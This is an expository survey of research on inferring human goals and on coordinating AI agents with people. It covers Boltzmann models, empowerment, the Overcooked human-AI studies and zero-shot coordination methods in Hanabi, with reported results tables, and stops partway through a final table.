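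They then used data from 60 people who had steered through a coloured grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus.

The pragmatic assistant did worst with people who were not teaching, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that it should do better than the literal assistant with people who were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were not teaching, while the teaching model better described only 70.0 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with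 this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

A model that predicts people's actions better does not necessarily infer their goals better. Milli and Dragan construct a small case in which one model gives the recorded actions four times the probability that another does. Yet when an observer uses the models to infer goals from those actions, the true goals get a joint probability of 0.125 under the better predictor and 0.148 under the worse one. The better predictor gains its advantage on actions that already reveal the goal, but it is less useful for inferring the goal from the one ambiguous action.

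### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explored whether a neural network might learn a model of a person if nobody can write down the right one. They used simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume something about how people plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, the observer is given the person's reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the other rewards. In the other, it is given no rewards, but training starts from a network that plans well, on the assumption that people are close to rational.

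The table gives the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first column is for an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour, and the others are for neural networks.

| Simulated person | Exact planner | Assumes Boltzmann | Learns planner, some rewards known | Learns planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
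| Overconfident | 97.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 96.1 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 71.9 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. However, for people who were biased but not random, the exact planner with a slightly wrong model did better than any network. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility. When they removed the near-rational starting point, the score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. The observer could still predict the person's actions, but it no longer had a basis for choosing the true reward over its opposite.

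### Asking in more than one way

People also reveal what they want by comparing options, correcting a robot, or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the Boltzmann formula to all of these by treating each as a choice:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person chose, the sum runs over everything they could have chosen, and ψ(c) is the course of events that a choice stands for. Suppose Alice can stop Bob, worth 0 to her, or let him carry on with a plan worth either 1 or −1 to her. With β = 1, she stops a bad plan 73 per cent of the time and a good one 27 per cent of the time. If Bob thought a good plan and a bad one equally likely before she stopped him, he should now be 73 per cent sure that the plan was bad.

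Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of feedback together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone, provided that each rules out some rewards the other does not. Most kinds of feedback from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so varying the environment may help more than adding kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) varies both the feedback and the environment, and selects the combinations that narrow down the reward most.

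Both still use the Boltzmann formula, so they address the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known. More feedback cannot resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because asking for a wine glass is also behaviour, and an Alice who wanted nothing and acted from habit could ask for one too.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Perhaps Bob could help without working out what Alice wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed an assistant that increases a person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control what happens around them. If a box blocks one of two doors, Bob can move it without knowing which room Alice is heading for.

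The usual measure of empowerment is the mutual information between the person's action a and a later state s⁺, which is the average of

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

If Alice is equally likely to try either door and both open, her choice determines which room she ends up in, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If both choices leave her in the same room, it is 0. Du and colleagues approximated empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the outcomes varied, a method that works only in simple environments.

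*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the simulations with neural networks that learn how much the person's action helps to predict later states. It also measures empowerment under the person's actual policy, so Bob gains nothing by unblocking a door that Alice would never use. The paper proves that high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for a Boltzmann-rational person, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. This average is over goals spread evenly across all possible rewards, so the proof does not guarantee a minimum reward for Alice's particular goal.

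The researchers tested the method in Overcooked with a partner cloned from human play. The scores for three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in every test. But the reward-inference assistant was hardly better than random in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third, so beating it is weak evidence against inferring goals in general. The tests also didn't include any real people.

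People do not always want more options. The same paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will limit their choice of holidays. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them. The method also requires someone to decide whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) put a bystander into a grid with the user and the assistant. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's power in 56 per cent of cases when the assistant had a body in the grid, and in 31 per cent when it did not. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, the figures were 61 and 58 per cent. Maximising empowerment did less harm than inferring the goal, but neither reliably protected the bystander.

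### If there is no single scale

All methods that infer a reward assume that one exists. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any two outcomes. If Berlin was right, some pairs have no correct ranking, and better data will not supply one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also questions whether people can always weigh their values against each other, and proposes that AI systems follow the norms of a social role instead. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that such norms can conflict in the same way.

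Behaviour gives little sign that a person cannot rank two options. Suppose someone cannot rank a career in music against one in law, but has to pick, and picks differently on different days. An assistant using the Boltzmann formula will conclude that the two careers are worth the same to them. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should lead the person to choose law, but for many people it would not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that such forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational. The paper keeps the assistance game but replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each value.

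Suppose Alice cares about how quick dinner is and how good it tastes, and cannot trade one against the other. An omelette scores 3 for speed and 1 for taste, a stew scores 1 and 3, and cold leftovers score 2 and 0. Bob can rule out the leftovers without any weights, because the omelette scores higher on both, but he cannot choose between the omelette and the stew.

Spizzirri argues that this only postpones the difficulty. When the assistant acts, it must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask, and nobody can answer a question about every decision. Arbitrary choices are also risky. If Bob switches from the omelette to the stew, and later from the stew to the leftovers, neither switch is clearly wrong, but Alice ends up with a dinner worse than the omelette in both respects. Bob can avoid this by remembering what he has already turned down. Asking is also less of a burden for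 a helper in one kitchen than for a system that decides for millions of people, since Bob needs to ask only when no option is best on every count and the difference matters to Alice.

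## Self-play agents tested with people, 2019

In an assistance game, Bob has to learn Alice's goal and coordinate with her at the same time. In 2019 this was too hard for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, except in tasks that needed little strategy. Researchers therefore worked on the two problems separately. Work on learning goals usually left out coordination by having the assistant learn from a person acting alone. Carroll and colleagues instead gave their agents the correct reward function and studied only whether the agents could work with people.

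Self-play and similar methods had already produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without playing against humans in training. Mixed teams of people and agents had also done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these teams did well because the agents were strong individual players, not because they coordinated well with people.

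### Why a partner's mistake can hurt

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why success in competition may not carry over to cooperation. In each game, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's reward to be low. The agent goes right, because it will get 3 even if the person makes their best reply, going left. If the person goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players want the same reward to be high. The agent goes left, because the person can then go right and earn both players 8. If the person goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

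An agent that allowed for mistakes might choose differently. If the person errs with probability p, going left is worth 8(1 − p) + p = 8 − 7p on average. If going right were worth 5 whatever the person did, the agent should go left only if p is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. An agent that assumes a perfect partner goes left however often the person errs.

### Making soup together

To test this on a larger scale, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, each player can move in one of four directions, interact with the object in front of them, or do nothing. A test game lasts 400 steps.

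The researchers designed five kitchens, and recruited pairs of people online to play in each:

| Kitchen | What the players have to coordinate | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a small space without colliding | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work, since one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Which way to go round a narrow ring | 16 |
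| Forced Coordination | Passing things over a counter, since only one player can reach the onions and dishes and only the other can reach the pots | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter, which is quicker than carrying them round it | 15 |

The researchers discarded unfinished games and those with scores that one person could roughly have matched alone. They used the rest for behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a player's next action from the current state. The resulting agents sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

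They split the games for each kitchen into two halves and trained separate clones on each. A clone from one half served as a training partner for agents. A clone from the other half became the proxy human, which stood in for a real person when the researchers tested the agents. They compared:

- a self-play agent
- a population agent, trained in a group of three in which a modified copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst
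- a human-aware agent, trained with the first clone
- the first clone itself, which only imitates people
- a "gold standard" agent, trained with the proxy human it would meet in the test

In most kitchens, the human-aware agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let it do all the work.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves. With the proxy human, their scores fell sharply, and they struggled to match even the imitating clone. The human-aware agent did much better and came closer to the gold standard.

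The fall is partly due to the proxy human being a weaker player, which limits what any partner can achieve with it. Even the gold standard was therefore lower than the self-play agents' score with each other. But when paired with the proxy, the self-play agents scored well below the gold standard, and the proxy's weakness cannot explain that gap.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that calculated a nearly optimal plan for both players, made its first move, and recalculated based on what its partner did. This was feasible in only two kitchens. The planner did badly with the proxy human, largely because it planned for an efficient partner and human play is much slower. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well. One that used the other clone as its model of the partner often got stuck in a loop with the proxy, and the loop could last for the rest of the game because neither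 player acted at random in this test.

### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with the self-play, population or human-aware agent. The human-aware agent did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The type of agent had a significant effect on scores in an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01). The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than each of the others.

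The effect was weaker with people than with the proxy human. Based on the reported figures, the type of agent accounts for only 5 to 6 per cent of the variation in scores left after allowing for the kitchen and the player's position. A reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper noted that the error bars were clearly apart in only two kitchens. The analysis also seems to treat each game as independent evidence, although each person played several, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

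The result also depends on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games in which people made no real effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what it would do. With those games included, F falls to 4.10 (p ≈ 0.02). The human-aware agent's advantage over the population agent remains significant, but its advantage over the self-play agent is no longer significant (p = 0.06).

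Carroll and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker effect. The clones were poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the human-aware agent had learned to expect the wrong behaviour there. It had also trained badly in one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it left most of the hard work to its partner. Real people, unlike the proxy human, could also learn to get good results from a self-play agent.

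In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually acted as if everyone would travel in the same direction for a given part of the job. If a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots. It also tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when taking a dish to collect soup.

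### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues' explanation is that self-play agents expect a partner like themselves. Consistent with this, the self-play and population agents' policies predicted the participants' next actions poorly, while the clones predicted them fairly well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) later found that neither self-play nor Boltzmann rationality predicted recorded human play better than chance in three of the kitchens. The paper's own model, unlike the Boltzmann formula, adjusts to each player's consistent mistakes, and it predicted players' actions nearly as well as a clone did.

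But Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation. Clones behave more randomly than trained agents, so the human-aware agent may simply have practised in a wider range of situations, in which case the clone's resemblance to a person would not matter. They thought this unlikely, because population training should also provide variety, and a planner can work out what to do in any situation, yet both did badly. This evidence is not decisive. The population had only three members, and the planner's failure shows that a wrong model of the partner can do harm, but not that it was the main problem for the agents that learned.

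Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the alternative directly. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, then trained ten more that started each practice game from a situation taken from games between different agents. These agents still practised only with themselves, so they had no opportunity to develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores when an agent played with a copy of itself and with the other agents trained in the same way:

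| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with itself | Ordinary self-play, with others | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Starting practice games from varied situations greatly improved the agents' scores with other agents in the last three kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. However, the starting situations came from games among the same agents that later played together in the test, so the agents had practised in situations similar to those in the test.

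The test also involved no people. In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents did as well with each other as with copies of themselves, yet Carroll and colleagues saw such agents fail to work smoothly with people in both kitchens. Gessler and colleagues saw similar failures when they played with the agents from the 2019 study. In Cramped Room, just putting plates on several counters could leave an agent standing in a corner.

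Carroll and colleagues hoped to train a single agent on many different kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Researchers have since done this, but *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that varied environments alone did not stop agents from forming conventions in a simple foraging task.

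### People adapt to the agent

When the self-play and population agents picked up a soup in Cramped Room, they always took the same route to deliver it, even if a person was standing in the way. People noticed this and moved, so the team's score improved even though the agent had learned nothing. This help benefits self-play agents most, because the human-aware agent needs less of it. The human-aware agent also never learned to use people's ability to adapt, since the clone it trained with could not adapt.

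McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, followed this process over 20 games in a copy of Cramped Room. The 23 people who played with a fixed self-play agent gradually took over more of the deliveries, but their teams' scores did not change significantly. The 18 pairs of people improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the job alone, so what its partner learned made little difference to the score.

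People may also make up for an agent that does not cooperate. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four later agents designed to work with strangers. They recorded how often people began a joint action, for example by putting an onion on the counter for the agent to pick up. In Counter Circuit, the agents failed to respond to 70 to 98 per cent of these attempts, but teams could still deliver soup because one player can do the whole job there. In Forced Coordination, which needs both players, the agents failed to respond to only about 40 per cent.

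### The same agent at human speed

Part of the difficulty may be that the agent is too fast. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) tested this by running one self-play policy at two speeds. In the first study, the agent acted on every frame of the game. In the second, it paused between actions for as long as human players had. After exclusions, 91 people had played with the fast agent and 85 with the slow one, and 62 pairs of people had played together for comparison. Each person played 20 games with one partner.

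The researchers divided the number of soups delivered by mixed teams of people and agents by the number delivered by all-human or all-AI teams, whichever was higher. A ratio above 1 would mean that the mixed teams did better than both. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slow one. Even at human speed, the mixed teams delivered significantly fewer soups than pairs of people (p = 0.04).

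The mixed teams' score rose from 0.13 to 0.75 partly because the researchers were dividing by a smaller number. Slowing the agent also slowed the all-AI teams, which had been far ahead of the human pairs and now only equalled them. Roessling and colleagues say that matching the agent's speed to the person's did not improve the team's overall performance.

The teams did divide the work differently depending on the agent's speed. With the fast agent, people did more than their partner of all three main jobs: filling pots, putting soup in dishes and delivering it. The division was clearer with the slow agent, which concentrated on onions while people did more of the later steps. The agent's policy, which determines what it does in a given situation, was the same in both studies. But it had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, so it had no experience with a person who seemed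 to stand still for many frames. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents at a variety of speeds.

### What a proxy human can show

A proxy human is cheap and, unlike a real person, can't get tired or try to annoy the agent. Every agent can play hundreds of games with exactly the same partner. A proxy also makes the gold standard possible, because an agent can train with it for millions of steps, more than any real person would tolerate. If an agent scores far below the gold standard, there must be a better way to play with that partner.

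It is harder to draw conclusions about real people. Carroll and colleagues note that their training clone was probably more like the proxy human than like a real person, because both were trained on the same kind of data with the same method. Testing with the proxy therefore favours the human-aware agent. The proxy also cannot learn during a game, which further disadvantages self-play agents.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58 per cent of the actions in the 2019 recordings of human play are "do nothing", possibly because the game ran too fast for people to react. Clones trained on these recordings spend most of their time standing still. Some researchers have therefore forbidden the clones to stand still, which gives later agents a different partner from the one in the original study. The rules have also varied between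 versions of the software, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Even a good clone may represent only some of the people it learned from. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared how much of the team's cooking and delivering the clones and the original players did, and found that the clones covered only part of the human range. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that a cloned player reproduced only some of the patterns in human play. They tested their own agents with people.

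*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* justifies using a proxy on the grounds that proxy scores matched real performance well in the 2019 study. That study compared only three kinds of agent with people, and they differed greatly in how they had trained. Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that proxies are less reliable for comparing agents that are more alike. Their average scores for the four later agents, known by their abbreviations, were:

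| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

The games with people may have been shorter, so the agents' ranking is more informative than their scores. In Counter Circuit, HSP came first with the proxy but third with people, while COLE rose from joint last of the four agents to first. The study had only 36 participants, so some of these changes could be due to chance. But choosing an agent for Counter Circuit by proxy score would have meant picking HSP, which scored little more than half as much with people as COLE did.

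## Coordinating without arbitrary conventions, 2020 onward

The human-aware agent in the 2019 Overcooked study used recordings of people to learn what to expect from a partner. Zero-shot coordination rules out such recordings, so researchers have looked for ways to train agents that never pick up habits a stranger couldn't guess. They have mostly tested these methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game that rewards private codes.

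### Hints and secret codes in Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered from 1 to 5. The players work together to build a pile in each colour, in ascending order, and score a point for every card they place, so a perfect score is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards and can see only the partner's. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a pile. The game ends if the team plays three cards that don't fit on a pile.

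Telling a partner both the colour and the number of a card takes two hints, so players can save one by agreeing on a code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play the first card from the left". Self-play agents develop such codes because each agent's partner is a copy that shares them, but agents from separate training runs develop different codes. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate runs, they scored barely above zero.

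### The odd lever

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a much smaller game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine higher-reward levers, since its copy will pull the same one. Chance decides which, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine, and their expected reward is about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the remaining lever, but self-play agents never settle on it because an agent can always get more with its copy by pulling another.

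Other-play changes what the agent maximises in training:

self-play: J(π₁, π₂)

other-play: E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, J is their expected return, and φ is a symmetry of the game, a relabelling of the actions, observations and states that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Training draws φ at random from all the symmetries. In the lever game, these are the ways of reordering the nine equal levers. If the policy is "pull lever 3", the relabelled partner pulls lever 3 one time in nine, so the policy's expected return under other-play is 0.11. No relabelling moves the odd lever, so the expected return of "pull the odd lever" is 0.9.

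In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. At the start of each practice game, Hu and colleagues give each player a different random colour scheme, so one player's blue may be the other's red. This breaks any code that gives blue a special meaning, but the literal content of a hint remains accurate because the hint, the cards and the piles all change colour together.

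Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
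| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered the agents' scores when they played with their own copies. But card prediction alone improved cross-play more than other-play alone did. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards, which are the same for every agent.

They then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two (p = 0.004). Both averages are higher than they would be under the usual scoring, because Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after a third wrong card instead of giving them zero. Pairs of people on one online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning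 on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

### Codes and ties that survive relabelling

Other-play can only use symmetries that the designer has listed. Listing them is easy for the colours in Hanabi and much harder in a cluttered kitchen. *Expected Return Symmetries* presents an algorithm that learns them, but the symmetries it finds are approximate, and it may miss some.

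Some codes don't depend on a symmetry. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are reordered. Codes based on numbers also work, because a 1 has to be played before a 2, so the numbers aren't interchangeable.

Treutlein and colleagues found another gap, which remains even if the designer knows every symmetry. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers, see what the other pulled, and then pull again. In each round they gain a point if they match and lose one if they don't. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so they have to choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they could both repeat their choice, or both switch. Either plan guarantees a point in the second round, and other-play rates them equally.

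Two players with the same plan earn 0.5 on average. The first round averages 0, and half the time they match and then gain a point in the second. A player who repeats and a player who switches average −0.5, because they lose a point in the second round after a first-round match that could have guaranteed success. If half of all training runs learn each plan, cross-play scores average 0.

Treutlein and colleagues' fix is to train several policies with other-play and choose among them by a rule that all the designers share. In their experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights assigned a number to every possible course of the game, and each designer kept the policy with the highest average number. They proved that this method is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it.

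Treutlein and colleagues consider an arbitrary tie-breaking rule unsatisfactory, since it is itself a convention agreed in advance. They suggest that designers should be free to agree on high-level ideas for an algorithm but not on code, parameters or random seeds. A shared preference for simple behaviour might then favour repeating whatever worked. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

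### Off-belief learning

A private code works only if the partner reads more into a move than its literal content. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevent agents from doing so at first, then let them do it in controlled steps:

1. Start with a policy π₀ that chooses moves at random.
2. When a player is about to move, work out what the hidden cards might be, as if π₀ had chosen every earlier move.
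3. For each available move, calculate the expected return if everyone follows a new policy, π₁, from now on.
4. Make π₁ favour the moves with the highest expected return.
5. To reach the next level, replace π₀ with π₁ and repeat.

If h is everything the player has seen and x is the full state of the game, including the hidden cards, the third and fourth steps are

Q(a | h) = E_x[ reward for a in x + expected return from following π₁ afterwards ]

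π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) / T)

where the average is over the states x that would be likely if π₀ had been playing. The temperature T is a small number that plays the part of 1/β in the Boltzmann formula.

A guessing game illustrates the method. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Bob gains 10 points for naming the right animal, loses 10 for naming the wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess.

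Self-play agents use the light as a code. They earn 10 points with partners who learned the same code and lose 10 with those who learned the reverse. Under off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had chosen at random, so he learns nothing from it. He declines to guess because a guess would earn 0 points on average. But Alice expects Bob to act sensibly from now on, so she can count on him to name an animal he can see. She therefore removes the barrier, for a net gain of 10 − 5 = 5 points.

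Off-belief learning treats only past actions as random. If Alice also expected Bob to choose at random after seeing the pet, removing the barrier would be worth about −4.8, so she would end the game.

Hu and colleagues ran the method on Hanabi and tested the agents with a model trained to imitate human players, using games from an online platform. K-level reasoning, in the second row, starts with a random player and trains each level as a best response to the one below.

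| Method | With itself | With other training runs | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agents score nearly 21 points without any conventions. They know both the colour and the number of more than 60 per cent of the cards they play. A level 2 agent expects its partner to share useful facts as a level 1 agent would, so it can infer that a card is probably worth playing because its partner hinted at it. Any agent could work out this convention from the rules.

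Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ and T lead to only one π₁, so separate training runs should agree, apart from approximation errors. The proof requires players to take turns. In a game with one simultaneous move, off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The designer can avoid this by ordering the moves and hiding the first from the second player, but that would not solve the lever game. The second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, so the expected reward would be 0.10 for each lever that gives a reward of 1 and 0.09 for the odd lever. Both players would again choose among the nine levers that give 1, for an average reward of 0.11.

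### Rewarding randomness

Standard training programs often give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps them exploring. The bonus is a constant α times the entropy of the agent's choice, and researchers usually keep α low. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a much larger α can stop arbitrary codes from forming. When training settles down, the policy has the form

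π(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) / α)

which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α. A high α makes the agent choose almost at random, so after training the researchers have it always take its most probable action.

They give an example in which two players each choose A, B or C at the same moment. If both choose A, or both choose B, they get 2. If one chooses A and the other B, they lose 2. If either chooses C, they get 1. Self-play agents settle on A or on B, and average 0 with each other if half of them settle on each. With a large enough α, the agent's partner chooses A and B equally often, each with some probability p. Choosing A is then worth

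2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p

while C is worth 1. C is the agent's most probable action, so after training it always chooses C. Like the robots that slow down whenever they meet, it gives up a little to avoid needing an agreement. In the experiments, agents began to do this at a value of α between 1.0 and 1.2.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative game of this general kind has a finite threshold for α. When α is above this threshold, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries, even though nobody has listed them. The proof covers an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient and stores a separate entry for each situation. They withdrew a stronger version, for training with noisy steps, after finding a mistake.

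In two-player Hanabi with α = 0.01, agents scored 24.51 when paired with themselves and 15.45 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Raising α to 0.05 left the first score almost unchanged at 24.48 but raised the cross-play score to 24.45, above the previous record of 24.30. With four players, the same change raised the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. A two-player run took a little over 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for level 6 of off-belief learning.

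The method fails when the best safe policy depends on a partner who acts reliably. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier loses 8 points instead of 5, doing so still nets 10 − 8 = 2 points if Bob names what he sees. But when α is high enough to keep the players from using a code, Bob's choices are too erratic for Alice to risk 8 points, so she takes 1 point instead.

The bonus also fails in the lever game. If it makes agents pull every lever about a tenth of the time, the levers that pay 1 are again worth slightly more than the one that pays 0.9. Other-play, the oldest of the three methods, is the only one that learns to choose the 0.9 lever.

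### The partner people prefer

All these methods aim for a high score, but a person may also care whether they can understand their partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants did not know which was which.

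The type of agent made no significant difference to the score (p = 0.709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They favoured it on nearly every question, including those about trust, reliability and understanding, and generally viewed the other-play agent negatively. Many participants were experienced Hanabi players, and beginners might have judged the agents differently. Scores rose between the first three games and the last three, so some of the team's performance came from people adapting to the agents.

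The preference may not extend to learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 241 people. Participants preferred some learned partners to rule-based ones, and rated SmartBot and the other-play agent about the same. The team's score only weakly predicted which partner people liked.

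### Harder tests than Hanabi

Separately trained agents now score 24.45 out of 25 in two-player Hanabi, so cross-play there can no longer distinguish the best methods. Overcooked had turned out to test mainly whether agents could handle unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues therefore built Overcooked V2, in which chance plays a part and one player may know something the other needs, such as which soup to make. Players can also lose points for wrong deliveries. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists the average scores. "Varied starts" again means that practice games began from many different situations.

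| Kitchen | Self-play, with itself | Self-play, with others | Varied starts, with others | Other-play, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 |
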